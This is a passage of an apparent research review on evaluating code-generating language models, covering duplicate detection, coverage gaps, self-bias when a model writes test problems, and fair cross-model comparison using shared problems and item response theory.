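Duplicates are hard to detect when the wording changes. Chen and colleagues measured the variety of DyCodeEval's rewritten problems by the overlap in short runs of words and the similarity of embeddings. The problems scored as diverse, even though they deliberately keep the original algorithm. By such measures, ten stories about splitting a string into words could count as ten different problems. *rStar-Coder* (2025) likewise describes some of its generated contest problems as new contexts for an unchanged algorithmic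 strategy.

Asking a language model whether a problem is new may not help much either. *AutoCode* found that models tend to combine familiar problem types and tricks rather than invent problems that need an original approach. Models largely agreed with one another about which problems were novel, but human experts often disagreed with them.

*Nemotron 3 Super* used another model to give each problem a title of about five to eight words, then removed problems with matching titles. An evaluator could also ask for titles that describe the algorithm and leave out the story. Comparing reference solutions would be even better, but Prism has none.

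### What the concept list leaves out

The 5,115 nodes cover only the problem space that Prism's designers defined. An evaluator could test every node and learn nothing about a skill the designers left out. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer et al., 2025) distinguishes "model gaps", where a model is weak, from "benchmark gaps", where a benchmark's coverage is unbalanced. Prism searches for model gaps and cannot find gaps in its own set of nodes.

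Concurrency is one of the skills missing from the tree, although some fixed benchmarks, such as CodeEval, include it. Suppose two parts of a program each add 1 to a shared counter that stands at 5. If both read the 5 before either writes its result, both write 6, and one addition is lost. This may happen only once in thousands of runs, so an ordinary unit test will usually pass despite the bug.

Adding "concurrency" to the concept list would therefore not be enough, because Prism's grading would miss many of the failures. *CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) uses a model checker, which tries the possible orders in which the parts of a program can run, up to a set limit. The benchmark has 43 Java problems based on a textbook, plus 72 variants. The checker also catches programs that never run anything in parallel, which could pass a unit test even though the task calls for concurrent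 code. When the researchers inspected the reported bugs by hand, 92% were real. However, the checker detects errors such as deadlocks and lost updates, so an evaluator would still need tests to confirm that the program computes the right result.

The tree also omits work on large codebases, which is much harder to reduce to a list. *SWE-Compass* (2025) sorts software work into eight types of task, such as fixing bugs and improving performance, eight programming scenarios and ten languages. That makes 640 combinations, so the benchmark's 2,000 tasks would provide only about three for each if spread evenly. Five difficulty levels would bring the total to 3,200 combinations, and each evaluation would cost far more than one on a LeetCode-style problem.

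### Whether these concepts predict failures in real work

The missing skills would matter less if short problems about sorting and recursion predicted how well a model handles real software. The evidence is mixed. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, took ten base models, which had not yet had the later training that teaches them to follow instructions and use tools. They compared the base models' scores on short coding tests with the scores of the finished models on SWE-bench Verified. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, and −1 means the opposite order:

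| Test of the base model | Rank correlation with SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| HumanEval (short functions) | −0.39 |
| MBPP (short functions) | 0.09 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest problems) | 0.46 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 0.76 |
| RepoBench (completing code that depends on other files) | 0.83 |

With ten models, a correlation must be above about 0.65 or below about -0.65 to be statistically significant, so the first three results are compatible with no relationship. Yu and colleagues suggest that HumanEval and MBPP predicted poorly partly because the models' scores were close together. This cannot be the whole explanation, since scores on RepoBench covered an even narrower range (73.2 to 82.8) than those on MBPP (67.2 to 86.0). The companies also trained their finished models in different ways, whose effects no test of a base model could measure.

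*Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (2025) provides contrary evidence. It tests how well models reason about data structures, one of Prism's ten concepts, and the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with their SWE-bench scores. The correlation is based on only six models, but it compares finished models with one another, which is closer to how an evaluator would use Prism.

Neither result shows that a weakness on one concept predicts a particular failure in real work. Strong models tend to do well on most tests, so overall scores on two tests can correlate highly even if the tests require different skills. A direct test would check whether a model that Prism finds weak at error handling, for example, fails more often than equally strong models on real tasks that involve error handling. Such a test would be difficult to run for some concepts, such as recursion. Sharifloo and colleagues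 found hardly any recursion in the solutions to the benchmarks they studied, so an evaluator might struggle to collect enough tasks that involve it.

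## Whether the problem writer skews results and whether models can be compared

GPT-4o mini wrote every problem in the preprint's experiments, including those that tested GPT-4o mini itself and the larger GPT-4o. Majdinasab and colleagues criticize earlier adaptive methods for using a language model as a judge, because the judge's biases limit the evaluation. A problem writer has less influence than a judge, since grades come from running the code, but its problems could still favor some target models over others.

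### How a writer can favor a model

A model may score higher on problems it wrote for several reasons. Their wording resembles its own output, so it is less likely to misread them. It may also tend to write problems it can solve. For example, if prompted for search problems, it might keep writing ones that need a binary search through a sorted list and never write one about finding a route through a maze. If the model also supplies the expected answers, it can make the same mistake in an answer and in its later solution, and the grading program will then mark the wrong solution as correct.

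*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured these effects in mathematics and language understanding, but not in code. Seven models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, each wrote a benchmark and then took all seven. To account for differences in difficulty, the researchers divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models. They defined self-bias as how much higher this ratio is on a model's own benchmark than on one written by humans.

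The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If a group of models averages 50%, a model that is average on human-written mathematics problems would therefore score about 55% on mathematics problems it wrote itself.

To isolate the effect of wording, Yuan and colleagues had each model rephrase human-written questions and kept the human answers. To isolate the effect of question choice, they used the model's own questions but had o3-mini, as a stand-in for humans, rephrase and answer them. To isolate the effect of wrong answers, they paired human-written questions with the model's answers.

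| Source of self-bias | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The three parts add up to more than the total, so they probably overlap. In both subjects, wrong answers matter far more than the other two.

### Tests on coding problems

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *UniCode*, had language models write new contest problems by changing or merging existing ones. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the main set. To check for bias, they had DeepSeek-R1 write another 104 problems and tested six models on both sets. For four of the models, they also give scores on LiveCodeBench, whose problems come from human contest organizers:

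| Model | o4-mini's problems | DeepSeek-R1's problems | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.7% | 72.5% | – |
| o4-mini | 66.9% | 70.2% | 74.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.6% | 61.6% | 73.1% |
| o3-mini | 55.1% | 51.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42.4% | 41.3% | 53.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.0% | 14.6% | – |

The models rank in the same order whether DeepSeek-R1 or o4-mini writes the problems, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.984. DeepSeek-R1 scored five points higher on its own problems than on o4-mini's, but GPT-5 improved by almost as much, and o4-mini also scored higher on DeepSeek-R1's problems than on its own.

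The fairest comparison is between the two models that wrote the problems. On its own problems, o4-mini leads DeepSeek-R1 by 10.3 points, and on DeepSeek-R1's it leads by 8.6. The difference of 1.7 points is the two models' combined advantage from solving their own problems. Treating the four scores as independent gives a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Self-bias as large as Yuan and colleagues found in mathematics would produce a combined advantage of about 10 points, which this experiment could easily have missed.

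Even when the correlation is close to 1, the gap between two models can change enough to matter to someone choosing between them. DeepSeek-R1 leads o3-mini by 10.1 points on LiveCodeBench and 10.6 on its own problems, but by only 1.5 on o4-mini's. The smaller lead may reflect a bias in o4-mini's problems toward o3-mini, another OpenAI model, although chance could also explain the change in a set of only 104 problems.

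A larger experiment tested whether models do better on problems written by a model from the same company. *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari et al., 2026) is a benchmark of 1,800 tasks in which a model fills in missing code. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote about a third of the tasks from the same prompts. The researchers then tested nine newer models and fitted a regression to predict which tasks each would pass, controlling for the model, the writer, the programming language, the type of task and the length of the missing code. Models performed only slightly differently on tasks written by a model from their own company, and the difference was not statistically significant.

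The rankings on the three writers' tasks had correlations of at least 0.91. That leaves room for some reordering, since the rank correlation would be 0.93 if eight of nine models traded places with a neighbor.

This is the best evidence on code, and it suggests that bias toward models related to the writer is small. But all three writers were older than the models tested, so the experiment shows whether GPT-4o's tasks favor a newer model such as GPT-5.5, not whether they favor GPT-4o itself. People also reviewed every task, whereas Prism tested GPT-4o mini on problems it had written itself, with no human review.

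Two other studies also suggest that models gain little advantage on problems written by their own family. Chou and colleagues built their coding benchmark entirely with DeepSeek models, yet Claude Opus 4 came first on it. DeepSeek-R1 removed problems it judged flawed, which raised its own score by 7.5 points, only slightly more than the gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro (7.0) and o3 (6.8). Chou and colleagues suspect a bias toward DeepSeek but consider it minimal. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) describes an experiment in which models from four families wrote problems about finding anomalies in text. Self-bias was close to zero, and no family had the top score on its own problems.

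The choice of problem writer can have a much larger effect on how often a model fails, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Flash in ProbeLLM's searches. A failure rate therefore means little unless the evaluator also names the problem writer.

### The writer's ceiling

A weak writer may be unable to produce problems hard enough to separate strong models. If two target models solve every problem GPT-4o mini can write, they will look equally good even if one is much better.

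However, a writer does not have to be able to solve its own problems. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, o4-mini wrote problems and then solved 66.1% of them on the first attempt and 83.5% within ten attempts. One way to produce problems that the writer can't reliably solve is to merge existing ones. In one example, o4-mini merged two contest problems. In the first, the solver must find two separate periods of years with the greatest total prosperity. In the second, the solver must find the smallest group that can complete a journey on which it loses and gains members. In the merged problem, the total from the first task adds recruits to the group in the second, so a solver has to get both right.

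Zheng and colleagues also examined 115 problems that no model had solved and removed nine as invalid. The other 106 suggest that a language model can write valid problems that are too hard for every model tested, including itself.

Checking the answers is often the greater limitation. The seven problem writers in Yuan and colleagues' mathematics experiment answered about 88% of their own questions correctly. A perfect solver would therefore score only about 88%, and a writer tested on its own questions could gain credit by repeating its mistakes. Zheng and colleagues reduced this problem by checking solutions against a brute-force program on small inputs and taking a majority vote on large ones.

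### How to test Prism's writer

GPT-4o mini writes the problems in Prism, which could bias the results but does not show that they are biased. It supplies only the problem statements, and each target model writes its own tests. Wrong answers, the largest source of self-bias in *Silencer*, can therefore help any target model that makes the same mistake in its tests and solutions. Any special advantage for GPT-4o mini would have to come from the wording and choice of problems.

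In mathematics, those two sources together raised a model's relative score by about 0.045. Prism's five target models had an average success rate of 38%, so an effect this large would add less than two points to GPT-4o mini's 44%. GPT-4o scored five points higher than GPT-4o mini, and Llama 3.1 405B scored eleven points higher, so the three would stay in the same order. But the effect could be larger in Prism, because each problem statement ends with an explanation of how its concepts apply, and GPT-4o mini may find its own explanations especially helpful.

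To test directly whether the problem writer skews results, an evaluator could pick a fixed list of nodes and have GPT-4o mini and a model from another company each write the same number of problems for every node. Both models would then attempt all the problems, graded by tests from a source independent of either. The list should be fixed because separate searches for each writer would soon reach different nodes, and the evaluator could not tell whether the problems or the mix of concepts had changed the scores.

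This test needs far more problems than a Prism tree contains. With success rates near 50%, measuring the combined home advantage to within five points would take about 1,500 problems from each writer. Comparing the models problem by problem would reduce that number somewhat, because they tend to fail on the same problems.

The evaluator should also repeat the full search with each writer to see whether the same weak concepts appear. If the models' shared weakness on dynamic programming disappeared with another writer, GPT-4o mini's problems would be the likely cause. Two searches with the same writer also give different results, so the evaluator would need several runs per writer to know how much change to expect by chance.

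Using several writers is a simpler precaution. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics experiment, improving the wording, topics and answers of individual questions reduced self-bias only from 0.12 to 0.10. Mixing questions from several writers then reduced it to 0.02. Much of this second reduction is dilution, since with five writers a model writes only a fifth of the questions it answers. Prism could choose a writer at random each time it visits a node.

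### Why different trees do not give comparable scores

Even if the problem writer is unbiased, two models with different trees have taken different tests. ProbeLLM also runs a separate search for each target model. Huang and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 62% of the questions in its MBPP-based search and Devstral, a coding model from Mistral, failed 50%. This does not show that Devstral is the better programmer, because the search may have found a weakness that leads to many failures sooner in Claude. The mix of questions also differed, because the broad mode, which looks for new topics, supplied 42% of Claude's questions and 27% of Devstral's.

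Comparing two models is still unfair if both are tested on problems chosen because one of them failed. Suppose models A and B each solve 70 of 100 problems. They both fail the same 15, and each also fails another 15 that the other solves. On a test made of the 30 problems that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 50%. A test made of B's failures gives the opposite result, although the models are equally good.

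Writing new problems of the same kinds would narrow the gap between A and B, since some of A's failures were bad luck. It would not close the gap if A has real weaknesses, because the evaluator chose those kinds of problems to target A's weaknesses and not B's.

Researchers found this effect in language benchmarks before adaptive generation became practical. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied a method that removes a benchmark's easy examples. It trains simple classifiers on the internal representations of one model, called the adversary, and discards the examples that the classifiers usually get right. They applied it to four benchmarks, using each of 18 models in turn as the adversary.

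On one benchmark, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before the filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45% (random guessing would score about 33%). The ranking also changed with the adversary. No model rose in the ranking when it served as the adversary, and almost all fell several places, apart from the weakest, which had no room to fall.

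The same happened when people wrote new examples to fool a particular model. In one such dataset, most models scored near chance on the two rounds targeting RoBERTa-Large, while RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance. Phang and colleagues warn that this evidence is limited because few datasets of this kind existed.

Chou and colleagues' benchmark is a more recent example that uses code. They removed easy problems by discarding those that a small DeepSeek model could solve. DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 47.1% to 25.7%, a relative loss of 45%. OpenAI's o3 lost 39% of its score and overtook DeepSeek-V3, which dropped from third to fourth among the five models. Similarity to the filtering model cannot be the only reason for large losses, because Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the weakest of the five, lost 57%. Weak models get more of their score from easy problems, so they lose a larger share when those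 problems are removed.

### Giving every model the same problems

The simplest remedy is to test all models on the same problems, chosen without regard to any one model's failures. Prism would also need to give the models the same tests instead of letting them write their own.

Another remedy is to test each model on every other model's tree. In the example above, the failures of A and B make up a pool of 45 different problems. Each model solves 15 of them, so they correctly tie. Both score 33%, much lower than their true rate of 70%, but the comparison is fair because both models' failures shaped the pool equally. To keep it fair in practice, the evaluator would have to give each search the same budget and each tree the same weight.

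Cross-testing does not work for a model added later. Suppose model C also solves 70 of the 100 problems. C will score higher than A and B on the pool unless the pool contains all 30 of its failures. To include C fairly, the evaluator must also run a search on C and test A and B on the problems that search finds. With eight models, there are 64 combinations of model and tree.

### Linking two models through shared problems

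If full cross-testing costs too much, a smaller set of shared problems can link the trees. In this invented example, each model takes 20 shared problems and 40 from its own tree:

| Model | Shared problems | Own tree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 of 20 (80%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 28 of 60 (47%) |
| B | 10 of 20 (50%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 34 of 60 (57%) |

B has the higher total, but A did better on the problems both models took, so A's own problems must have been harder, at least for A.

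Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, makes this reasoning precise by putting model ability and problem difficulty on one scale. In a common version, the probability that a model solves a problem is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the problem's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the problem separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance.

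In the example, if a is 1 for every problem and the shared problems have difficulty 0, A's 80% on them corresponds to an ability of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and B's 50% to an ability of 0. A solves only 30% of the problems in its own tree, so their difficulty must be 2.23. The same calculation gives a difficulty of −0.41 for the problems in B's tree. The formula then predicts that A would solve 86% of B's problems and B only 10% of A's.

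Neither prediction is reliable. With only 20 shared problems, the 30-point difference between the models has a margin of error of about 28 points. The formula also gives each model a single ability value, which cannot capture the specific weaknesses the search looks for. If A's tree consists mostly of recursion problems because A is unusually bad at recursion, B might solve far more than 10% of them. Giving both models a few problems from each tree would reveal this. The evaluator could then estimate a separate ability for each concept, but would need enough shared problems for each.

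### Choosing problems from a fixed pool

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) describes a way to compare models that were given different problems. The method uses earlier models' answers to an existing benchmark to estimate each problem's difficulty and discrimination, then chooses problems to suit each new model. A strong model can receive harder problems than a weak one without being penalized, because the ability estimate accounts for the problems' difficulty.

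*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the rule for choosing the next problem. At each step, the program takes the unused problem with the most information about the model's ability, which is

a² · P · (1 − P)

With a = 1, a problem that the model has a 50% chance of solving has an information value of 0.25. A problem it has a 5% chance of solving has a value of only 0.0475, so it would take about five such problems to learn as much about the model's ability. Prism's second phase favors problems that the target model nearly always fails, so it is an inefficient way to measure ability.

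The rule also helps avoid some faulty problems. If a problem's test rejects every correct solution, strong models fail the problem as often as weak ones, so its discrimination is close to zero and the program will rarely choose it.

These estimates require answers from many models to the same problem, and a newly written problem has none. An adaptive generator could instead estimate one difficulty for each node, using all the models tested there. This would require less testing, but it assumes that the problems at a node are about equally hard. A fixed pool of problems avoids that assumption, but it cannot be used to test whether a weakness extends to kinds of problems that the pool lacks.

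### Rating what a problem demands

A demand scale would let an evaluator rate a new problem before any model has answered it, by comparing what the problem requires with written descriptions of each level. The 2026 *Nature* paper *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation* proposes common scales for AI systems. A scale for coding might run from a single calculation to a program whose parts must all stay consistent as the data changes. If two models' trees both contain problems at the fourth level, the evaluator can compare the models' success rates on them.

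Prism's difficulty labels are only a crude version of such a scale, because nobody rates the finished problems. A language model could rate them, but it may overlook the same difficulties as the problem writer, so people should check a sample of its ratings.

Matching problems by level does not remove the effect of the search either. If A's tree contains fourth-level problems that the search kept because A failed them, A will still look worse than it is. The evaluator should use the scale to choose which kinds of problem to compare the models on, then give both models new problems at the same levels.
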